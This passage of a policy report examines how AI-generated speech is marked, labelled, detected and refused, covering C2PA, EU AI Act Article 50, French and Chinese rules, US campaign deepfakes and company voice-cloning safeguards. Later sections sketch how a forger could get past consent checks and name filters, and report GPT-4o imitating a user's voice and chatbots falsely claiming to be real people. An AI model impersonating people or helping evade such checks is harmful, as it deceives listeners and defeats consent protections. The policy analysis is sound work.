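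An audit of search results by the research group AI Forensics had similar results. About half of the TikTok posts with synthetic images had an AI label, compared with 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram sample was only 13 posts. None of these audits used signed recordings of genuine speech. Label counts also do not show how often the credential itself survived, because a platform can read a credential, act on it and then discard it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

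Supporters reply that this is a failure of will, which pressure or law could correct. YouTube has been able to label genuine footage since October 2024, when it introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice for suitably signed videos, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). California passed a law in October 2025 requiring large platforms to show users any information in a file that indicates whether AI made or altered it.

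European rules are weaker on this point. The EU code of practice only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata that AI companies attach (Slaughter and May, 2026). The platforms' most recent changes also focus on finding AI content. X is testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026), and Instagram is putting more of the burden on creators to label their own AI images and videos (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). Neither change would help viewers confirm that a speech is genuine.

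A person who receives the original file, for example by email, can check it without the platform's help. Since May 2026, users have been able to ask Google's Gemini app to check a file for content credentials, Indicator reported. Public tools for finding AI marks were poor when the law began to require them. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies with AI generators and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised all the test images from its own company's generator. Poor implementation is therefore not a reason to prefer marking to signing.

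### Live calls

Credentials were designed for files, and a telephone call has no file to sign. Someone who hears a relative's cloned voice on the phone therefore has no credentials to check. Even if the White House had signed every speech the president gave, the fake Biden call would have sounded the same.

Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, extends it to live video for broadcasting and streaming, according to C2PA. Streaming services send video as a series of short segments, and a full credential on every segment takes up bandwidth. In Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026), engineers instead used temporary session keys to sign the segments of one stream. This added 0.56% to the data, compared with about 5% for the older method in earlier work on low-bandwidth video. A minister's live address could therefore carry proof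 of its origin with little extra data, though viewers would need a player that checks it.

The system does not cover private calls. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that companies such as Pindrop and Netarx are adding continuous fraud detection to live conversations. These tools search for signs of deception instead of relying on proof from an honest caller. A person at home who receives a call from a supposed relative can get some of the same assurance by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number.

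### Anonymous speakers

Some people who speak truthfully cannot safely sign their recordings. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, discusses a scenario from a WITNESS report on privacy. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. If the software has written her details into the footage's credential, the footage could expose her, even though she has never used AI.

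C2PA responds that its standard is voluntary and that an editor can redact chosen assertions, in which case the new credential records that a redaction took place. A newsroom could also verify the footage privately and publish it under its own signature. Journalists have long protected sources in this way, and it works well for a source who finds a willing newsroom and knows that the file contains a name. It doesn't help a witness who posts directly to social media under a false name. That person's unsigned video would look more suspicious as signing spread. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, so its warning is more about how companies design credentials than whether credentials should exist.

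### False statements and unwelcome recordings

Critics also point out that a valid signature does not make a statement true, since a minister can sign a lie. This objection does not undermine the case for signing attributed speech, because the listener wants to know whether the minister said the words, and a signed lie is hard to disown later. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity and leaves listeners to judge the signer's honesty.

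The problem is more damaging when only the recording device signs the file. A forger could play a cloned voice through a good loudspeaker into a recorder that signs its files. The credential would correctly show that the sound came from a microphone, and every check would succeed. The file would lack an identity signature from the minister's office, but listeners would notice only if they knew to expect one.

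Speakers also choose what to sign. A politician's office will sign a party conference speech but not a recording of the politician insulting voters over dinner. The public often most needs proof of the second kind, since the politician may claim that it is fake. A signature from the recording device would help, and equipment makers have begun to provide one. In 2025 Sony launched a professional video camera for journalists that supports C2PA, according to Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026). But recordings like the one at dinner are usually made on a phone, not a professional camera.

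Finally, signatures can prove that someone made a statement but not that they never made it. Version 2.3 can attach credentials to plain text documents, so Scott Shambaugh could in principle have signed everything he published about his dispute with the AI agent. Readers could then have confirmed that the quotations in Ars Technica were not in any of those pages, but they still would not have known whether he had said them to the reporter in an interview.

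### Searching for a person's likeness

YouTube's likeness detection avoids some of these difficulties by searching for a person's face, which requires neither a mark on the fake nor a signature on the genuine recording. An adult who wants protection submits a government identity document and a short video of their face, from which YouTube builds a template, a mathematical description of the face. The system scans each new upload once and lists videos in which AI may have generated or altered that face. The person, who knows whether they consented to a video, can then ask for its removal or leave it up.

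YouTube began offering its likeness detection tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, but would not say who was in it, even when asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). By May it had opened the tool to all creators aged 18 and over in the countries where it operates, according to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026).

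A match does not guarantee removal. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube promises to protect parody and satire, including when they target world leaders. Since August 2026, an enrolled person has also been able to file a claim that can block a video completely. Rijo lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute it: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or otherwise in the public interest, AI did not make or alter the video, or the claimed content does not appear in it. The third ground gives uploaders a way to dispute a claim from a politician who wants to suppress genuine footage. YouTube does not accept an AI label as a substitute for permission.

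In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices to its likeness detection, which already covered faces, before the end of the year (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*). Macdonald describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate (*YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, 2026). If the tool uses voice only to support a face match, it could miss speech in a cloned voice played over a still photograph of a landscape. On 4 December YouTube began to release a separate tool that searches for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices (Diab, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026).

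The method requires more from the people it protects than a watermark does. They have to enrol, give YouTube biometric data, which it may keep for up to three years after they last sign in, and review the matches, some of which will be genuine clips of themselves. The system does not scan videos from before they enrolled, and it covers only one platform, so it cannot find a voice message or a forged letter. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* also observed that YouTube had not shared enough about accuracy, false positives or removals to show that the tool is more than an alert system.

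## The case for telling the audience

Watermarks and content credentials help only people who run a detector or open the credential. A voter who picks up the phone and hears a familiar voice does neither. Supporters of labelling therefore want whoever publishes imitated speech to disclose the imitation in words or sounds that anyone can notice, no later than when the audience first sees or hears the speech.

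Requiring speakers to tell the audience puts the duty on the person who knows whether the speech is AI-generated. In January 2024, many New Hampshire voters had no way to tell that the president's voice was cloned, but Kramer could have told them in the first sentence of the call. Few people would then have believed that the president was asking them not to vote.

Labelling also restricts speech less than a ban does. A campaign can still show a synthetic version of its opponent, and a comedian can still imitate the president, but neither can pass the imitation off as a real recording. Even so, Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that proposals for federal rules on campaign deepfakes in the United States have met First Amendment objections.

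A labelling rule is fairly simple to enforce. The regulator has to show that AI made the speech, that people would take it for genuine and that there was no adequate notice. It does not have to prove that the words were false, that they did damage or that the publisher meant to deceive, which are often the hardest points in a defamation or fraud case.

A fraudster who clones a grandchild's voice will not disclose it, even if the law requires it. Labelling rules work mainly on identifiable publishers, such as campaigns, advertisers and broadcasters. Some of these publishers do make convincing imitations, for example in American campaign advertisements in 2025 and 2026.

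### The European test for a deepfake

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act makes labelling deepfakes compulsory. Companies, public bodies and individuals who use an AI system professionally ("deployers") must disclose that AI generated or altered any deepfake they produce with it. Under Article 50(5), the disclosure must be clear and made by the time a person first sees or hears the content. Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems received four extra months to start marking their output, but deployers received no extra time for labelling.

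The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, place, event or other thing, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

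A good voice clone easily passes the first part of this test, which requires a high level of similarity to the person but not an identical match. The Commission includes voice among the personal characteristics that can be imitated. It also interprets "existing" to include a person who could plausibly exist, so the rule covers an invented newsreader as well as a cloned one.

Judging whether the content falsely appears authentic is harder, because a deployer has to consider how close the resemblance is, what the content conveys, where it will appear and what the audience there expects. The publisher's intention is irrelevant because the rule is meant to inform listeners, who are just as mistaken if a producer cloned a presenter only to save studio time.

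The Commission also rejects the idea of a single average listener. If the audience is likely to include children, older people or others who know little about AI, it may be enough that the clone would mislead them. Deployers do not have to allow for strangers passing the content on to an audience nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Content can be a deepfake if it would mislead its audience about either its authenticity (whether it comes from the source it appears to come from) or its truthfulness (whether it is factually correct). A recording of a voice clone reading out a statement that a minister really made is truthful but not authentic, so it is a deepfake if listeners would think the minister was speaking. The minister's consent does not change this. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the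 year's results, which a company would presumably make with the chief executive's approval.

Other examples concern voices. Cloning the voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a guest for a discussion of the news creates a deepfake. An AI voice for a fictional character in an audiobook or game is not a deepfake as long as listeners are not deceived about who is narrating. Reducing noise or evening out the volume of a radio broadcast is also acceptable if it changes neither the words nor the way the speakers say them. By that reasoning, a few cloned words spliced into a genuine interview would normally require a label.

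The largest gap concerns private individuals, who have no duty to label when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission explicitly applies this exemption to people who spread their deepfakes on social media, though anyone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, although the Commission urges them to preserve labels. A hobbyist's clone of a prime minister could therefore reach a large audience without anyone having a duty under Article 50(4) to label it. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills the gap by listing prominent markings among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

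### What listeners should hear

Deployers cannot rely on the provider's watermark to meet their duty, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without a tool. Under the second section of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, deployers should open audio with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language, either in the language of the content or in English. They should also show a visual label if the listener has a screen, as on a phone or in many cars.

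Someone who tunes in late will miss a disclaimer at the start. For long or live audio, the code therefore calls for reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. It does not specify the interval. If a long recording has a three-second reminder every five minutes, a 40-second clip cut from a random point will contain a complete reminder only about one time in eight. Video is easier to label because a caption can stay on the screen, and the code encourages publishers to keep it there for as long as the deepfake lasts.

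Publishers may use a recognisable sound, or earcon, instead of a spoken disclaimer. A short tone interrupts less and needs no translation, but it means nothing to people who have not learned it. The code therefore allows this option only with measures to explain the sound, such as a public information campaign. A task force is to develop a common sound for the EU.

The Commission supplies free icons for visual labels. They use the letters "AI", and some versions add "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with the extra word better.

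The law is more lenient towards works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose a deepfake, but they can do it in a way that does not spoil the work. For a radio comedy that uses a clone of the prime minister's voice, the broadcaster could put the notice beside the programme in its app. For a film, a cinema could print the notice on the ticket.

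The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly because the lighter rule for evidently creative or satirical work could become a loophole. The audience must be able to recognise the satire from its style, its setting or their own expectations. An image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy would qualify, but a realistic image of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical or similar purpose, would not. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the normal rule applies. Publishers who use the lighter rule must still respect the imitated person's other rights.

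### The gap for text

The definition of a deepfake in EU law covers only images, audio and video, not text. A separate rule in Article 50(4) applies to AI-generated or AI-altered text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer must disclose the use of AI unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

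The European Commission tries to prevent sham reviews. A reviewer with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The public should be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easily.

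The exception is sensible because without it, every press release drafted with a chatbot would need a label, and readers might soon ignore the labels. The minister did make the Estonian speech, so it is also sensible that the watermarked English translation needs no label once a human has properly checked it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The exception works less well when the named speaker is not involved. Suppose a lobby group asks a chatbot to write a first-person article in which the transport minister announces a fuel tax, then publishes it on the group's website under the minister's name. The table shows how the disclosure rules would treat the same words in different forms.

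| How the false statement reaches people | Disclosure under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| The group publishes it in a clone of the minister's voice | Required, because the recording is a deepfake |
| The group publishes it as text that nobody has reviewed | Required under the rule for text |
| The group reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility | Not required if the review was genuine |
| The group emails the text to one journalist | Not required, because private correspondence is not published text |
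| A private individual posts it, as text or audio, for personal reasons | Not required |
| A chatbot posing as the minister says it in conversation | The provider must ensure that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious |

The third row depends on what a reviewer has to check. A reviewer who checked only the tax figures would miss the forgery, which a call to the minister's office would reveal. The Commission requires fact-checking but does not specify that the reviewer must confirm a named person's words with that person. A regulator could reasonably decide that fact-checking includes checking who said something. The group would then lose the exception, but the AI Act would only require it to disclose that AI had generated the text. Readers could still believe that the minister had commissioned the draft and approved it.

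An invented quotation is more likely to go unlabelled. Suppose a European news site made the same mistake as Ars Technica. If an editor had checked the quotations with the person quoted, the site would not have published them. If nobody had checked them, the site could not rely on the exception and would have to label the AI-generated text. But the reporter and the editor would both believe the quotations were real, so neither would know there was anything to label.

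Even a careful site might put one notice at the top for the whole article. The European Commission's code allows publishers to label only the part that AI wrote, which would be more useful to the person misquoted. Newsrooms can do this only if they know which part AI wrote.

Under these rules, the medium can matter more than whether the speaker stands behind the words. A minister who approves an AI-written statement can publish it as text without a label, but the same statement needs a label if the office releases it in an authorised clone of the minister's voice. The difference is defensible because a voice recording, unlike a press release, suggests that the person spoke. But it means the weakest rule applies to invented written statements, which are the easiest to produce.

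### Disclosure rules elsewhere

French law treats the problem as an offence against the person imitated. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code originally covered publishing a montage of someone's words or image without their consent. A member of the Assemblée nationale pointed out in a question to the justice minister that a computer-generated image involves no montage, since nobody has joined existing pictures together. A law in force since May 2024 extended the offence to AI-generated content. According to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, the offence now covers audiovisual content that reproduces a person's image or speech without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or the publisher expressly discloses that it is.

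A French publisher can therefore comply with this article by obtaining consent, making the imitation obvious or labelling it. Under the EU rule, consent does not remove the need for a label. The French offence is also part of the general criminal law, so it is not limited to professional users. The French Ministry of Justice (2024) lists it among offences against a person's representation, alongside identity theft and invasions of privacy.

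An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed replacing "publish" with wording that means bringing the content to the attention of the public or a third party, which would cover a cloned voice message sent to one person. A purely written statement is not audiovisual content, so France's deepfake offence has much the same gap for text as the EU's deepfake rule.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add labels that people can see or hear when their output could confuse the public. Platforms must also check a file's metadata for AI information and add their own notice. Depending on the evidence, the notice describes the content as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated.

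Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, including private individuals, whom the EU exempts. An AI service may provide output without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service's terms make the user responsible for labelling. The service must then keep records for at least six months, so an authority that later finds an unlabelled clone may be able to trace who requested it.

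The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a compulsory Chinese standard, requires a sound file to carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The notice must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, at a normal speaking speed of about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that speed, the six characters for "generated by artificial intelligence" take two to three seconds. Few listeners will recognise Morse code without being taught, so the rhythm has the same drawback as Europe's earcon.

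Chinese publishers may put the audio label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. If the label is at the end, a listener could hear an entire cloned statement before learning that it was synthetic. The EU rule on first exposure is meant to prevent this.

China's rules on text are stricter than Europe's. The standard lists chat and writing tools that simulate a real human, along with voice imitation, among the services that need labels. The Measures make no exception for text that an editor has reviewed. If a Chinese chatbot wrote the minister's fuel-tax article, the label would have to appear with the text or on the screen around it, and a user who posted the article would have to declare that it was AI-generated. A forger could still retype the words without the label, but the Measures prohibit maliciously removing or hiding one.

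The United States has no comparable national rule for campaigns. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI voluntarily. According to Dale, about half the states have laws on campaign deepfakes, many of which only require disclosure. Texas has one of the strictest. It makes publishing a deepfake video a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, but only within 30 days of an election and only if the creator intended to deceive and to harm a candidate or influence the result. Under such a law, prosecutors have to prove intent, which is not part of the EU test.

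### What to put in a label

An "AI-generated" label does not show whether the person said the words. The European Commission acknowledges this limit in its code, under which labels are meant to reveal the artificial origin of content, not whether it is trustworthy. Public descriptions can suggest that labels do more, as when Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) described the goal of the EU rules as letting Europeans know immediately whether online content is "real or fake".

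An American campaign advertisement shows why the difference matters. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) released a 30-second video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grinning and repeating, "Every day gets better for us". The video is synthetic, but Schumer had said those words to the news site Punchbowl, which published them only as text, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). In Punchbowl's article, he went on to explain that Democrats had prepared to make health care the focus.

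The NRSC described the video as "visualizing" Schumer's comment and noted that it included an AI disclaimer. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small type in a bottom corner, and YouTube added its own notice about altered or synthetic content. Both labels were accurate, but viewers could still draw the wrong conclusion. They might miss the labels and think Schumer had grinned and repeated the line on camera, or read them and conclude that he had never said it.

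The committee defended the video by saying that the words were Schumer's own. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have placed the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. A printed quotation reports only what someone said, while the synthetic video added an invented tone of voice and facial expression. Under the EU test, the video would probably be a deepfake despite the real quotation, because viewers could take it for authentic footage.

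In March 2026 the committee went further with an 85-second video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In it, a synthetic Talarico reads out the real Talarico's social media posts. Between posts he praises them with remarks such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!", according to the NRSC's transcript. Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made those remarks. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the use of his real words but would not comment on the additions.

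The same "AI GENERATED" label covers both the real posts and the invented remarks. A narrator calls the video a "dramatic reading", which hints that it is staged but does not tell viewers which lines are invented. PolitiFact later explained that the posts were real and the clips of him reading them were not, a distinction the label could have included.

The label was also faint and very small for more than a minute, and Farid told Dale that he had missed it when he first watched the video. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* called it "all but invisible". There would be less dispute about whether a label is visible under China's standard, which requires the lettering on a video label to be at least 5% as high as the shortest side of the picture, or 54 of 1,080 pixels on a standard high-definition screen.

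The notices in this table would give, in a few short sentences, the information that the two words leave out, however large the lettering.

| Speech | A more informative label |
|---|---|
| The Schumer advertisement | "AI-made video. Schumer gave this quotation to Punchbowl, which published it as text." |
| The Talarico advertisement | "AI-made video. The posts are real. We invented the comments between them." |
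| The Biden call | "AI-made voice. President Biden did not say or approve this message." |
| An authorised dub of a minister's speech | "AI-made English voice. The minister gave this speech in Estonian and approved the translation." |

The Schumer label's 13 words would take about five seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute. That is a sixth of a 30-second advertisement, so a campaign would have reason to object to a spoken version. Showing the label on screen would add no time. The EU code already encourages publishers to add a second layer to the icon with details of what AI changed, and that layer could also give the source of the words. Viewers might not open it, so the most important fact would need to be visible without opening it.

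Under European Commission guidelines, providers must already design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as writing to people or making bookings) to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A rule for attributed speech could likewise require the publisher to state whether the named person said or approved the words.

Publishers could lie about who wrote or approved the words in a clip, but a false statement that Schumer approved a video would be easier to disprove than the vague impression that a realistic clip leaves. Usually only the publisher can label the source of the words, because doing so requires knowing where the script came from. A platform that reads a file's metadata can report that AI made the voice, but not whose words the clip contains.

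## The case for refusal without consent or a label

Anyone who edits a recording can easily cut out a spoken disclaimer. Forgers can just as easily crop a caption out of a video or copy a statement without the notice above it. Supporters of refusal therefore want the company that runs the model to refuse before it generates the words. If every cloning service had refused to copy President Biden's voice in January 2024, Kramer would have needed a human impressionist, and voters would not have had to notice a label or run a detector.

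This is also the best moment to ask about consent, because software cannot determine it from a finished recording. When a customer uploads a sample of someone's voice, the company can insist on hearing from that person before it makes the clone.

But the company knows little at that stage about how the customer will use the speech. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, treats scams as hard to stop through a model's own behaviour because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards. OpenAI deals with scams mainly at the system level, where it can monitor accounts and respond to reports. A workable rule for refusal has to rest on something a company can check when the request arrives.

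The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) made a much more sweeping argument in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, where he called companies' creation of fake people "an immoral act of vandalism". In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wants the law to ban both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others, much as it treats forged banknotes. He argues that the fakes would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned to expose them. Democracy depends on citizens' informed consent, and he also fears that systems able to exploit their anxieties would talk them into policies that leave them open to further manipulation.

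Besides a ban, Dennett wanted a watermark comparable to the pattern that protects most of the world's currencies. Phones, computers and televisions would be built to interrupt fake messages with a warning. People who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for any misuse of their products.

Dennett objected to all AI systems that pass for people, not only those that simulate real individuals, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* His objection would cover an invented online companion but hardly a false quotation in a news article, since no reader thinks they are talking to the quotation. Müller and Choong inferred from their listening game that distrust of genuine speech is growing, which is consistent with Dennett's worry about trust. But such distrust is much less serious than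 the destruction of human freedom that he predicted counterfeit people could cause.

### Three rules for refusal

A company could refuse to imitate any real person, refuse unless the person consents, or refuse unless the output itself carries a label. These rules have very different effects on the same requests.

| Request | No imitation at all | Consent required | Label required in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
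| The Biden call | Refused | Refused | Allowed only with a notice in the audio |
| A patient's speech device | Refused | Allowed | Allowed only with a notice in the audio |
| An authorised dub of a minister's speech | Refused | Allowed | Allowed only with a notice in the audio |
| A comedian's clone of the prime minister | Refused | Refused unless the prime minister agrees | Allowed only with a notice in the audio |

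A total ban is the simplest rule, because the company does not have to verify anyone's permission or judge anyone's motives. Under it, a model could still report what a politician really said, or read it aloud in a voice that belongs to nobody. But the ban would also stop a patient from speaking through a synthetic version of their own voice, which makes it hard to defend as a general rule.

Requiring consent leaves the decision with the person who has the most at stake, but it also lets politicians veto satire of themselves. And because the dead cannot consent, somebody has to decide whether their heirs may consent for them.

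If the rule requires only a label, the company does not have to check anyone's identity, but the person imitated cannot veto a clip, even a humiliating one. This rule also has the weakness that led people to favour refusal, because a forger can request a labelled clip and cut off the label. Requiring consent fits the argument for early action better, because a person who has refused permission does not depend on a label staying in place.

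A company could also accept either consent or a label, and refuse only when both are missing. The patient could then speak without an announcement before each sentence, and the comedian could go ahead by using a label. The risk would be limited to labelled imitations of people who had not agreed to them.

### What companies prohibit

The companies' published rules combine these ideas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to all its services, while its *Service terms* (2026) add conditions for particular products, including Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description. An archived version of Anthropic's usage policy dealt with false attribution, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a separate clause on posing as a human. ElevenLabs describes its safeguards in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026).

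| Company and scope | Operative words | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, use of a person's likeness or voice | "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Consent and deception |
| OpenAI, all uses | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Deception |
| OpenAI, copying a voice with Prompt-to-Voice | "without express consent and all necessary rights" | Consent, with a separate duty to disclose |
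| Anthropic, archived policy on impersonating real entities | "without consent or legal right" | Deception and consent |
| ConductAtlas, quoting Anthropic on posing as a human | "convince a natural person that they are communicating with a natural person" | Deception about being human |
| ElevenLabs, uploaded voice samples | "block the creation of voices belonging to high-risk individuals" | Who the person is |

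OpenAI's general rule on likeness applies only if the person has not consented and the result could confuse people about what is authentic. The rule would therefore not prohibit a comedian's obvious parody of a prime minister, even without permission. It would also not prohibit a completely convincing avatar of a chief executive who had agreed to it, although the European Commission would call that avatar a deepfake and require a label.

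For Prompt-to-Voice, OpenAI drops the condition about confusion. Customers may not reproduce anyone's voice without express consent, even for an obvious joke. They must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated and leave OpenAI's indicators of its origin in place. These duties apply even to an authorised voice, so the policy is stricter than a consent rule alone. But OpenAI relies on customers' promise to add the notice and cannot be sure that listeners will hear it.

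OpenAI also prohibits using its services for political campaigning. A party that used them to make an advertisement like the Talarico video would break that rule no matter how large the label was. Separately, users may not distribute ChatGPT's spoken replies as standalone recordings.

The clause that ConductAtlas quotes concerns whether listeners know that a machine is talking, not whose words it is giving. If a chatbot introduced itself as an AI version of the transport minister and then invented the minister's views on fuel tax, users would know they weren't talking to a human, so this clause would not apply. Anthropic's archived clause on falsely attributing content might apply if users believed the views were the minister's.

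Complaints from performers have also changed the rules. In October 2025 the actor Bryan Cranston objected after people used OpenAI's video app, Sora, to make deepfakes of him without consent or payment. OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about protecting voices and likenesses, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company promised individuals "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated".

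Later safeguards for Sora 2, the model behind the app, combined consent with marking. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, users who uploaded pictures of people had to attest that those people had consented, and shared videos made from the pictures always carried watermarks. The attestation relied only on the user's word, but Sora's "characters" feature gave people more control by letting them decide who could use their appearance and voice, and later withdraw permission.

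### How a product can refuse

Besides writing policies for customers, companies can build limits into the product. The simplest is to offer only preset voices, as OpenAI did with its speaking model GPT-4o after an incident during testing in 2024. According to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*, the model shouted "No!" and continued in an imitation of the user's voice, apparently because of background noise and without anyone trying to provoke it.

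Restricting a product to preset voices limits what customers can request, but the underlying model may be able to do much more. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes a speech model that can copy a speaker's voice from a 15-second sample and its transcript, without retraining for that speaker. Willison (2024) was surprised to learn that the six preset voices OpenAI had released in November 2023 also came from 15-second samples, recorded by professional actors. The same system could presumably have copied a politician's voice from any short interview.

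Even a preset voice can cause a dispute about consent. Scarlett Johansson declined to take part in an OpenAI voice project and later objected that one of its chatbot voices sounded "eerily similar" to her own, as Zampano recalls in *Italy’s Meloni follows pop stars in seeking to trademark her voice*. OpenAI denied imitating her intentionally and withdrew the voice. A company can ask permission from everyone it records and still produce a voice that the public takes for someone else's.

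Prompt-to-Voice raises a similar difficulty, because customers create a voice by describing its pitch, accent, texture and pace. OpenAI tells developers in its guide not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. A filter could easily catch a president's name, but it would have more trouble catching a customer who left out the name and adjusted the description until the voice sounded like the president's.

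Services that clone voices from recordings can compare each sample with the voices of people they refuse to copy. ElevenLabs calls its list "No Go Voices". It covers public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people, and the company expands it as new election campaigns begin. The check works even if the customer gives no name, because the software examines the voice itself. It does not protect a grandchild whose voice a fraudster has taken from a family video. It might also hinder a minister who wants an authorised dub, unless the company makes an exception.

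A consent check can protect people who are not famous. To clone a voice with OpenAI's service, a customer must supply two recordings. In the first, the speaker agrees to have a synthetic voice made by reading a set sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice". OpenAI publishes the sentence in 16 languages, and the check fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. The system rejects the request if the two voices do not match. OpenAI limits the service to customers it has approved, and each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way.

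A forger is unlikely to find the consent sentence in a politician's recorded speeches. But because the wording is public and never changes, the forger could clone the politician's voice using a tool with weaker safeguards, generate the sentence in that voice, and upload the recording.

ElevenLabs's Voice CAPTCHA makes this harder. The software writes a new script each time, the user reads it aloud in real time, and the software compares the reading with the uploaded sample. A recording prepared in advance would contain the wrong words, so a forger would need a second tool that could speak the new script in the stolen voice during the test. This is probably still possible, since speech software can now respond within seconds.

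Neither check shows that the speaker approved a particular statement. OpenAI's check requires the speaker to agree to a synthetic model of their voice, and ElevenLabs' check tests whether the user's voice matches the sample. An actor can pass either one before a customer has written the scripts. For attributed speech, permission would be more useful if it also covered the words, or at least the subjects and the people who may use the voice. Sora's controls over who could use a character came closer to this than a single recorded sentence does.

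A provider can enforce a label rule by having its system insert a spoken disclaimer into every file. Unlike asking customers to disclose, this guarantees that the notice is there when the file leaves the service, even if the customer would have forgotten it. A disclaimer at the start is easy to trim, and repeating it under the speech would make it harder to remove but ruin most legitimate uses. The equivalent for written words is a line at the top labelling the text as an AI imitation, which a user can delete in a second.

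### Whether the model is claiming to be someone

Refusing every request to write in a real person's name would prevent much ordinary work, since staff routinely draft speeches and letters for other people. A narrower rule could depend on who is asserting what. To assert something is to present it as true and invite the listener to rely on it. A speechwriter who types "I will not raise fuel tax" for a minister is not making that promise, and neither is an actor who says it while playing the minister on stage.

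By the same reasoning, a model is not claiming to be the person when it drafts lines for a user or plays a part that everyone in the conversation knows about. But a chatbot that answers a stranger's message as the minister is making that claim, because the stranger has no reason to think "I" means anyone else.

In the *Question Time* experiment, the researchers who requested the answers knew that a model was writing them. Participants formed a false belief only when the researchers presented the answers as coming from the programme. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the chatbots made the false claim themselves, in direct conversation.

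The philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel worked on DigiDan, a chatbot trained on Dennett's writings, and Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that the project may have contributed to his unease. A user who knows what DigiDan is can treat its answers as guesses about Dennett's views. If someone copies an answer into an essay as Dennett's own words, that person makes the false claim.

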